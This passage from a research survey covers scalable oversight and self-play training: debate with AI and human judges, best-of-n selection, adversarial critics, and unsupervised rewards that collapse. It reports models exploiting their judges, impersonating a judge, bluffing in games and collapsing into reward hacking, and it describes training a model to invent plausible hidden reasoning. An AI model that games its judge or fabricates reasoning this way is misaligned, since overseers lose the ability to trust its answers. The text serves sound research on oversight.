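The scores with a critic hardly move, while the scores without one climb. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the answerer's defence and construct its own test, which seems to have pushed the smaller judge into overruling correct solutions when it had no critic to go by. About half of the 14 points therefore came from a handicapped baseline, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the sturdier figure. (Simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, so there is no neutral prompt to fall back on.)

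In the last two rows, the same model serves as answerer, critic and judge. This arrangement matters most to anyone hoping to do without a separate judge, but the critic adds only two or three points, and the smaller gain is not statistically significant.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because an answerer who keeps defending its solution can talk the judge into a mistake. On the puzzles, hearing the defence made Opus 4.5 much less likely to reject a right answer (from 21.0% of verdicts to 2.5%) but much more likely to approve a wrong one (from 16.0% to 27.7%). A lone judge in training usually reads only the solution, so the solution by itself is a fairer baseline. The three original successes still beat that baseline by a comfortable margin.

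In the follow-up's mathematics experiments, debate scored higher than consultancy in all three model pairings. Compared with letting the judge read only the solution, debate scored five points higher with the larger Qwen pairing, the same with gpt-oss, and five points lower with the smaller Qwen pairing.

Giving the judge more text doesn't explain the gains on code. A second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own answer, did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points.

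A faulty answer key can also distort these measurements. In an earlier experiment on a different set of coding problems, debate appeared to triple the judge's rate of approving wrong programs, from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to bad tests. One problem required a series of dates that included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved, and the test marked the programs wrong. The researchers found some flaw in 57% of the tasks.

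### Selecting from a large pool instead of training

None of this shows what happens when models are strongly optimised to win. Training would show it, but training runs are expensive and hard to repeat with small changes. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, proposes a cheaper substitute, which is to sample many outputs from the model without training it and favour the ones that would have won.

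In best-of-$n$ selection, the model draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. With a pool of $N$ answers ranked from worst (1) to best ($N$), the probability of ending up with the answer at rank $k$ is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that all $n$ draws rank $k$ or lower, and the second removes the cases where all of them rank below $k$. In a pool of 50, a single draw returns the top answer 2% of the time. Best-of-10 returns it 18% of the time and almost never returns the answer at rank 25. Raising $n$ imitates a longer training run, and the formula can be applied to the same pool with any value of $n$.

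Debate needs two nested selections. For each solution, the critic draws $m$ critiques and keeps the one that makes the judge score the solution lowest. The average resulting score is the solution's value. The answerer then runs best-of-$n$ over solutions using these values, and the researchers compute how often the selected solution is right. Because $n$ and $m$ are separate, they can strengthen one player without changing the other, which is difficult in a training run where both share parameters.

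For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced over 52,000 texts per question and cost about $500 each time, which is why the main experiment covers only 28 questions. The questions came from programming contests, an earlier and easier set of ARC puzzles, and proofs in the Lean proof language. The judge, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, answered "yes" or "no", and the score was the probability it assigned to "yes".

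When the answerer competed for the judge's approval without a critic, its programs won approval more often but were correct less often, so even this mild selection was enough to exploit the judge. On the ARC puzzles, however, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic removed the exploitation on programs and reduced it on proofs. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy in any of the three domains.

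This can happen because selection depends only on how the solutions rank. Suppose the judge alone gives a wrong program 0.8 and a right one 0.7. An ordinary critique might lower the scores to 0.3 and 0.6, which puts the right program first. The harshest critique might lower them to 0.1 and 0.4, but this gains nothing because the ranking is the same. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the strongest critique mostly did not. Much of the benefit may come from asking several times, and little from the adversarial contest.

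The null result is tentative because uncertainty grows as selection concentrates on a few extreme samples. Arcadia Alignment says it cannot tell from its data whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming questions, because they more often found an input on which the program fails.

In one of those successes, a program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. According to a weak critique, the formula gave the right answer in each of several small cases. The judge's score after that critique was 0.59. According to a strong critique, the formula gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours, when the right answer is 4. The judge's score after that critique was zero. The formula does fail on that case, so the judge reached the correct verdict, but it did so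 by accepting a wrong calculation. The right answer is 5, because it takes one move out, one move back, and three more on average to reach the other neighbour.

Arcadia's results on rebuttals seem to contradict those of Elasky and colleagues. In the three pairings where a critic helped, Elasky and colleagues found that removing every speech after the critic's opening changed between 1% and 6% of verdicts and did not lower the judge's score. Arcadia found that a rebuttal raised accuracy on programs and ARC puzzles, even when the answerer in the comparison without a rebuttal had a larger thinking budget, though it lowered accuracy on proofs. The critics' instructions probably explain much of the difference. Arcadia forbade its critic to concede, so the critic attacked right answers, which then needed a defence. A critic that is allowed to concede can agree with a right answer, which leaves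 the answerer nothing to rebut.

### Whether a fixed critic is enough

Frozen critics did not help in preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, although Arcadia's finding suggests saving compute by prompting a critic and optimising only the answerer.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is the amount of optimisation. Best-of-20 can make an answer at most 20 times as likely, so if a model impersonates its judge in one solution out of 10,000, the trick will appear in at most one out of 500 after selection. Training has no such limit, and in DeepMind's run without a critic it spread the same kind of trick to nearly every solution. Selection also treats each question separately, so a trick that succeeds on one question doesn't become more common on the next. A frozen critic may handle the mistakes a model makes naturally but fail against habits the model develops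 later, because the critic never changes in response.

The critics may also have differed in quality. Arcadia's critic was a much stronger model than its judge. DeepMind doesn't say which frozen models it used, but if they were no better than the judge at spotting errors, we would expect them to fail under Elasky's first condition. The judges differed too. Arcadia's gave one-word verdicts, though letting it reason before answering changed little on the programming questions.

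Neither result is strong evidence on its own. DeepMind's is one sentence about preliminary runs, with no figures, and Arcadia's is based on a few dozen questions. The results are compatible if a frozen critic is enough under light pressure but fails under heavy pressure. Comparing accuracy over two full training runs, one with a strong frozen critic and one with a trained critic, would test this directly and show how much of debate's benefit comes from self-play.

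### People and models as judges

All the judges so far have been AI models, but in the original case for debate the judge was a person. Carro and colleagues tested both as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic passenger flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it. They were recruited so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that no supersonic aircraft has ever flown reliably.

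Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement is statistically significant, but scores start below chance and end not far above it. The two groups also started ten points apart, and the gap of about nine points between their final scores could easily be luck in groups this small. The debate did move people in the right direction, but this doesn't show that human oversight is reliable.

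The results for AI judges are more mixed than the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, suggests:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
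| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models already knew the answers, so debate had little to correct. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed the models to adopt a true or a false general belief. People who began with the false belief went from 20% correct to 44%. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% to 8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. But a model may keep a belief because it was instructed to hold it, even though the prompt also allowed it to change its mind, so its resistance isn't quite the same as a person's stubbornness.

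By final accuracy on these particular questions, nearly any of the larger models is a better choice of judge than a person. But debate is meant for questions whose answers the judge doesn't already know, and there the ability to be argued out of a mistake matters more than prior knowledge. That ability varied so much from judge to judge that a good result with people is little evidence that an AI replacement would do as well. We also can't infer much about people from results with an AI judge. A person might be better or worse than the AI judge was at resisting the capital letters and invented quotations of DeepMind's critic.

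Adding more AI judges was no substitute for using a better one. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than panels of three, and requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, because judges with the right answer often switched their answers to match the others. When seven judges came from different models and were assigned different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues changed the models and personas together, so their result doesn't show which helped. A simple vote of three human judges who had read the same debate was 62.5% accurate, and discussing it first did not improve accuracy.

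## Can a tool, a game rule or human-written examples take the rater's place?

In the debate experiments, a person or a model had to read the argument and rule on it. Other adversarial methods decide the outcome with a database lookup, a test run, the rules of a game or a collection of existing text. Under the broad definition, a program that checks answers also counts as an external rater. Most of these checks are much narrower than a judge, and each covers only part of what makes an answer good, but they are harder to influence with flattery.

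### Testing one suspected error

*RLAC*, short for "Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic" (November 2025), trains a policy with the game that scores an answer by its worst objection. The derivation starts from the probability that an answer meets every requirement. With $V(x,y,c)$ again 1 for a requirement that the answer meets and 0 for one that it breaks, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\prod_{c} V(x,y,c)\Big]$$

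A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the product equals its smallest factor. A critic $\kappa$ that picks requirements to test can push the average result down to that smallest factor, by always naming a requirement the answer breaks, but no further:

$$\prod_{c} V(x,y,c) = \min_{c} V(x,y,c) = \min_{\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\kappa(\cdot\mid x,y)}\left[V(x,y,c)\right]$$

Substituting the last expression into the goal gives the max-min game. An outside program, the validator, tests the one requirement that the critic names.

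Suppose a prompt asks for a biography of Albert Einstein, and the policy writes ten versions. For each version, the critic gives the number of a sentence and a claim of at most eight words that it considers false, such as that Einstein was born in New York City. The validator first checks that the sentence makes this claim, so that the critic can't succeed by inventing an error. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. The policy is trained by direct preference optimization to prefer versions where the claim was true over versions where it was false. The critic is trained with the same algorithm on four suspected errors per version, favouring those that identified a false claim over those that named a true claim or one the sentence didn't make.

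The test measured FactScore, the share of a biography's claims that are true. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the score from 0.653 to 0.889. FactTune-FS, an existing method that checks every claim, reached 0.867 but needed 439,000 checks, 5.7 times RLAC's 77,000. RLAC's score dipped slightly at first because the critic had not yet learned to find real mistakes. The validator also used FactScore for its lookups, so any errors in FactScore could inflate the gain. This affects the comparison with FactTune-FS less, because that method also trained on FactScore.

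A smaller Qwen model shows what the critic and the validator each contributed:

| Training | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Critic, with random verdicts instead of the validator's | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic and validator | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic and validator | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

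Training against the critic didn't help when the verdicts were random. The frozen critic led to the highest FactScore, but partly because the policy learned to write less. The trained critic led to 3.8 more true claims per biography than the frozen one and 1.1 more false ones, so about 78% of the extra claims were true. *RLAC* treats this as a success for the trained critic, though someone who minds errors more than omissions might prefer the frozen one. FactScore can't settle which critic is better because it gives no credit for completeness and could give full marks to a biography of Einstein that left out relativity.

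For code, the critic writes an input on which it expects the program to fail. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on that input and compares the outputs. The training problems came without reference solutions, so the researchers generated them with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, one of the two models they trained, and kept those that passed nearly all the tests supplied with the problems. The check was therefore only partly independent of the policy, and it would miss a bug that the reference solution shared with the policy's program.

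This model averaged 56.6 across several coding benchmarks after training, up from 55.1 before. A method that runs all the supplied tests averaged 55.9. RLAC used 192,000 test runs and the other method 7.86 million, but much of that reduction came from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the policy scored 93.3% with a trained critic and 92.1% with a frozen one, a difference of two problems. The change in the critics' tests over three rounds is more informative. The share that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the frozen critic but stayed above 39% for the trained one.

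### Learning from who won

A game needs no reference answers because its rules determine the winner. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a game called Adversarial Taboo in a method known as SPAG. An attacker knows a secret word and, without saying it, tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it before that happens, but loses if the guess is wrong. A program decides the result by searching the conversation for the word.

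The models of the time could not follow these rules reliably, so the researchers first trained them to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself. The models then went through three rounds of self-play, using words from a list of 50,000. Llama 2 7B's average score on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after self-play. But the self-play stage also mixed in ordinary instruction data, and imitation plus that data alone reached 51.2, so the game itself accounts for about 1.4 points. Baichuan 2 13B gained about one point in the same comparison, and its score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, ended slightly below where it began.

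Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, reported much larger effects from training on tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game. One policy played both sides, and the game program gave 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks unrelated to the games, mostly in mathematics.

| Model | Before | After imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model | After self-play |
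|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not been through the usual training to follow instructions, gained eight to ten points, while the other two gained two points or less. Some of the larger gains may come from learning to work through a question and finish with an answer, which ordinary post-training also teaches. Not just any reward produces these gains, though, because training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse. Training against a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped at first and then stalled. The policy's win rate against that model rose from 0% to 62.5%, which the researchers take as a sign that the policy had found weaknesses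 to exploit.

The transcripts suggest which reasoning habits may have carried over from the games to mathematics. In one poker hand, the model holds the lowest card and its opponent bets. It calculates that calling is certain to lose two chips and folding loses one, so it folds. The researchers had GPT-4.1 look for habits like this in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems call for them. These frequencies don't prove that the games caused the better solutions.

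Later work also finds transfer, with similar limits. *Stratagem* (2026) reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and code. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adds guidance from a search through possible moves and reports that the mathematics average of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 24.1 to 36.6. But it describes the transfer as conditional, and a larger Qwen model that already reasoned at length had little room to improve in mathematics.

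The result of a game can't be used to check who is president of South Africa, whether a summary is good, or how the winner reasoned. In SPIRAL, the two player roles have different chances of winning, so the method subtracts a separate running average of past results for each role before updating the policy. The game's rules didn't penalize empty explanations, and without this subtraction the model kept making moves while its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%.

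Games can also reward deception. Bluffing can help a player win at poker, and the attacker in Taboo wins by misleading its partner. Cheng and colleagues warn that they did not study whether their models learned to bluff or cheat outside the game.

### Telling real text from generated text

Human writing can serve as a check even when nobody grades it. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014 mainly for making images. A generator produces images, and a discriminator sees a mixture of these and real photographs and estimates the probability that each is real. The discriminator learns to tell them apart, and the generator learns to fool it. For an image $x$, the best possible estimate is

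$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the probabilities of $x$ among real and generated images. If $x$ is three times as likely among real images, $D$ is 0.75. Once the generator matches the real images, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, and the generator has nothing more to learn from it.

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) applied the idea to language models in 2024. The model learns to prefer human-written answers to those of its previous version, then becomes the opponent in the next round. It has the same ceiling, because the model stops improving once its answers look like the examples. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses such methods as a form of imitation. In a six-round test of the paper's variant on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on four benchmarks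 levelled off after the third round.

Developers often train a small model on a stronger model's answers, preferably together with the reasoning behind them, but some leading companies now hide that reasoning. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) describes a Qwen model trained to invent it. Given a conversation and its final answer, this generator writes a chain of reasoning that leads to the answer. A critic then compares the chain with genuine reasoning from Qwen3.8-Max, a larger model in the same family, rather than with human-written examples.

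Wang first tried a discriminator smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, it had learned to separate human-written from generated text by superficial differences. It scored well on examples it hadn't seen, but the generator learned nothing useful from its judgments. Wang concluded that the discriminator must be at least as large as the generator. In debate, a judge can be weaker than the policy because a critic points out the error, but a discriminator has no critic to help it.

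GPT-6.1-SOL, an OpenAI model that took no part in the training, estimated how likely each piece of reasoning was to be genuine. The generator's reasoning averaged 0.54 before five rounds of adversarial training and 0.68 after them, compared with 0.66 for genuine reasoning. When the critic picked the best of four attempts, the average rose to 0.82. Invented reasoning that scores higher than genuine reasoning probably exaggerates the family's style. Wang states that these figures measure authenticity, not correctness.

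The invented reasoning was still useful as training data. Wang trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,000 answers by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, once with Fable's own reasoning and once with the invented reasoning. The model trained on invented reasoning scored 68.3% on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, and 59.5% on MBPP+, another coding test. The model trained on Fable's reasoning scored 64.6% and 52.4%. Each score comes from a single run, and the HumanEval+ score of the model trained on Fable's reasoning fell from 66% to 34% during training before recovering to 65%, so a gap of under four points on that test means little. The lead on MBPP+ is more reliable because it held at every checkpoint. But Wang trained no comparison model on reasoning from before the adversarial rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the critic contributed to either result.

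### Questions from documents

Documents can also supply answers to questions. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2025) has one model play two roles. As the proposer, it reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. As the solver, it has to answer without seeing the passage. The passage gives the proposer information that the solver may lack, whereas in self-play without documents both roles have the same information.

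The solver earns 1 for matching the proposer's answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on $s$, the share of eight attempts that succeed:

$$R_{\text{proposer}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(s(1-s)-0.25\right)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

This reward reaches its maximum of 1 when four attempts succeed. It is 0.82 for two successes, 0.37 for one and 0.04 for none, so the proposer has less reason to propose very hard questions than under the $1-s$ reward of *Absolute Zero*.

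One passage gives the sizes and distances of the Sun and the Moon. Early in training, the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later it invented a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse and asked how far away the star is. The solver at first guessed that stars are about a thousand times farther away than moons, but later used the proportion between size and distance to get the right answer, about 150 million kilometres.

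Averages over eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose for all four base models:

| Model | Before | After SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B-Hybrid-Base | 14.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base | 20.5 | 32.4 |

Without the documents, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 in the matching run with them. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the documents. Keeping the documents but replacing the proposer's reward with the $1-s$ rule also gave 40.7, so the reward mattered about as much as the documents did.

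The choice of documents largely determined what the model learned. With mathematical documents alone, its average score rose from 40.3 to 53.4 in mathematics but only from 27.9 to 29.8 in general reasoning. With general documents alone, its average rose to 44.4 in mathematics and 37.0 in general reasoning.

SPICE's weak point is that it relies on the proposer model to interpret human-written passages correctly. It accepts a question if its format is valid, and no one confirms that the answer follows from the text. If the proposer misreads a table, the solver loses reward for being right. The reward offers some protection, because the proposer earns almost nothing for a question that the solver never answers "correctly", but it offers none when both models share the same misunderstanding.

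### What scored the answers in "data-free" training

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, describes a method that needs no training data. A proposer writes instructions, a solver follows them, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver scores badly. The instructions got steadily harder. After 1,000 rounds, one called for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank.

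Instruction-following has no built-in rule for picking a winner, so the reported experiments scored responses with a reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, on which a group of annotators worked for about nine months. Its developers trained the model on 26 million pairs of responses, each with one response marked as preferred. People had verified some of these labels, using search engines where facts were in dispute. Language models produced many of the others, guided by human-labelled examples, and further automatic filtering relied on reward models from this work.

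A frozen copy of the starting model added a second score from 0 to 7, based on written criteria such as whether the user would probably like the response's style. The training was free of data only in that nobody supplied the instructions, since human preferences still came in through the reward model.

Kuba and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with self-play and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of the original model. The trained model won 40.6% of the comparisons. No improvement would mean about 33%, since the original model wins, ties and loses equally often against itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of existing instructions, with the same reward model, gave 40.9%. Continuing to train that second model with self-play raised its win rate to 43.1%, but doing so without the second score lowered it to 40.0%. The method can apparently replace a collection of prompts,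 but the experiment didn't test whether it can replace a rater.

The choice of rater also mattered a great deal. With an older reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when they had nothing to do with programming, and higher rewards didn't lead to better results in the comparisons. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that where no verified answers exist, the reward model's judgment limits how good the policy can become. A later version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, for ICLR 2026, adds tests in mathematics and coding, and its abstract still attributes the improvement to "self-play alone".

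### What each check leaves unscored

Training doesn't reward qualities that a check doesn't cover, and it will weaken them if that makes winning easier. For example, biographies got shorter in training against a frozen critic, and SPIRAL's players stopped explaining their moves.

| Check | What it covers | What it leaves unscored |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia lookup in *RLAC* | Whether the claim that the critic names is true | Omissions, relevance, and claims that Wikipedia can't settle |
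| Test runs in *RLAC* | The program's output on the inputs that the critic tries | Readable code, other inputs, and bugs that the reference shares |
| Result of a game | Who won under the rules | Facts about the world, honesty, and the quality of the reasoning |
| Discriminator | Resemblance to the examples | Truth, and any way of being better than the examples |
| Documents in *SPICE* | Agreement with the answer that the proposer took from the text | Whether that answer is right, and questions without a short answer |
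| Reward model in *Language Self-Play* | Overall quality, as the reward model estimates it | Whatever the reward model gets wrong |

Only the reward model in the last row scores a whole answer to an ordinary request, and it is itself an external rater, with the usual risk of reward hacking. The narrower checks can replace a rater where a lookup, a test or a short answer captures most of what people want. A developer training a policy to write good advice or fair summaries could use them to catch false claims, but would need another source for the rest of the reward.

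## What happens when nothing outside the model scores its answers?

Without a lookup, a game program, documents or a reward model, the only training signal comes from the model's own answers, the probabilities it assigns them and its evaluations of them. The strong claim requires training to work with that signal alone. Researchers have tried this many times since 2025, mostly in mathematics, where they can hide the answer key during training and use it afterwards to check the results.

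### Agreement, confidence and self-grading

When nothing outside the model scores its answers, the most common reward is based on a majority vote. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gives the answer 12 nine times. Those nine attempts get a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, even if 12 is wrong. This should favor correct answers if the wrong ones tend to differ from each other. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) made the method popular in 2025.

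Confidence rewards score how confident the model is instead of using a vote. One favours low entropy, meaning the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. Another, self-certainty, favours distributions that are far from an even spread over all tokens.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, compared these rewards with ordinary training on correct answers. They trained four models on the harder levels of MATH and averaged their scores on seven tests of mathematics, code and science:

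| Model | Before | Majority vote | Low entropy | Self-certainty | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 44.8 | 47.1 |

Voting came within a point of training on correct answers for three of the four models. Confidence rewards helped the Qwen models but had almost no effect on the Llama models.

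In self-grading, the model reads its own solution and judges it. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked the model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. The grader used the model's current parameters, so every update also changed the grader. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and kept pace with training on the answer key. Some of that gain probably came from better formatting, since a base model often fails to put its final number where the scoring program looks for it.

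### The vote that ends a debate

A debate among copies can also supply the vote. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, had several agents, usually three, answer each question separately. If the answers match, the debate ends there. Otherwise each agent looks for errors in its own answer, names a flaw in the other solutions and may revise, for up to five rounds. A majority vote settles whatever disagreement is left. (Under an older and looser prompt, agents too often dropped a right answer for another agent's confident wrong one.) A single model then trains on the reward

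$$r = 2\,[y=y^{*}] + 0.5\,F + 0.5\,e^{-|y|/120}$$

where $y^{*}$ is the debate's answer, the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, $F$ is 1 if the format is right, and $|y|$ is the length in tokens. A well-formatted response of 120 tokens earns 2.68 if it matches the debate and 0.68 if it doesn't.

After one round of debate and training, accuracy on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, rose by an average of 8.9 points across six open models. The three-agent debates had already scored about 6.5 points above the single models, so most of the gain came from training one model to give the answer that three would have agreed on. A second round added at most 0.8 points and often lowered accuracy. It is unclear whether the feedback came only from the model being trained, because the pool of debaters could include other models and the paper's appendix lists an "answer correctness reward" without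 identifying the answer it uses.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses only copies of one model. Three copies answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. The researchers then train the model to prefer the majority's final responses over the minority's. This training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MATH from 22.9% to 46.0% when it worked alone, and from 32.8% to 59.7% when three copies debated. Training the model only to imitate the majority's solutions left its solo score at 23.2%, so the contrast with minority solutions seems to matter a great deal. A 256-token limit on responses probably held down the scores before training, although the researchers report that the gains persist without the limit.

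The copies in both experiments cooperate, and none is rewarded for refuting another. Srivastava and colleagues' data weakly suggest that the arguments mattered less than the agreement. Training only on problems that had led to at least one round of criticism gave 4.4 points less, on average, than training on all problems, including those where the agents agreed at once. But the restricted set was smaller, which may explain the difference.

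### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trace the gains from voting and confidence rewards to sharpening, which makes a model's most likely answers more likely whether or not they are right. When the objective includes a penalty for leaving the starting policy, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

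Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Under a majority vote the winning answer has $r=1$ and every other answer has $r=0$, so only the winner's probability gets multiplied by more than 1.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.40, one wrong answer with probability 0.45, and other answers with probability 0.15 in total. Let β be 0.5. With enough samples, that wrong answer wins the vote, and its multiplier is $e^{2}$, or about 7.39.

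| Answer | Starting probability | After multiplying | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer that wins the vote | 0.45 | 3.33 | 0.86 |
| The right answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The two leading answers were nearly tied, and now the wrong one is about eight times as likely as the right one. If the right answer had started at 0.45 and the wrong one at 0.40, the same calculation would have raised the right answer to 0.86. A second round raises the leading answer to 0.98. He and colleagues prove that its probability tends to 1, provided that the same answer keeps winning and every update makes it more likely. In real training, with perhaps eight samples and a near tie, the right answer would sometimes win the vote, so the outcome is less certain.

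Sharpening can raise accuracy a lot without adding any knowledge. Suppose a model's most frequent answer is right on 70 out of 100 problems, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, its most frequent answer is wrong, and it gives the right answer 20% of the time. Average accuracy is 48%. After complete sharpening, the model always gives its most frequent answer, so average accuracy rises to 70%, while accuracy on those 30 problems falls to zero. Sharpening alone can never raise average accuracy above 70%.

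He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong.

### The rise and the fall

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on about 17,000 mathematics problems, its accuracy on contest problems at first matched or exceeded that of a copy trained on correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had already described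 the same pattern of better reasoning followed by reward hacking. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every problem, so its answer always matches the majority.

The other rewards fail in different ways. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response leads to very short responses, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Rewarding low entropy leads to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Rentschler and Roberts kept their self-grading run going long after accuracy levelled off, and it collapsed too, with solutions full of assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the grades of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

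Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, considers this failure structural because self-grading assumes that a model's verdict on an answer it is shown tracks whether the answer is right. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes a related problem, in which a confidently wrong model over-rewards its own mistakes and so reinforces them.

Self-grading held up better on Countdown, a task where checking is far easier than solving. The player combines given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. He et al. rewarded two small Qwen models according to the models' own verdicts on their expressions. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200 and then recovered, while the actual success rate kept rising. A base model managed this with only one of two grading prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions managed it with both. The models can check the arithmetic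 almost as well as a calculator, so the result may not carry over to problems that are harder to check.

He and colleagues also use the timing of collapse as a measurement, which they call the Model Collapse Step. It is the training step at which reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those an answer key would give, falls below 1%. Suppose three of ten samples give the wrong answer that wins the vote, one gives the right answer, and six give other wrong answers. Those six correctly receive 0, so reward accuracy is 60% even though the vote is wrong. Once all ten samples give the winning wrong answer, reward accuracy is zero.

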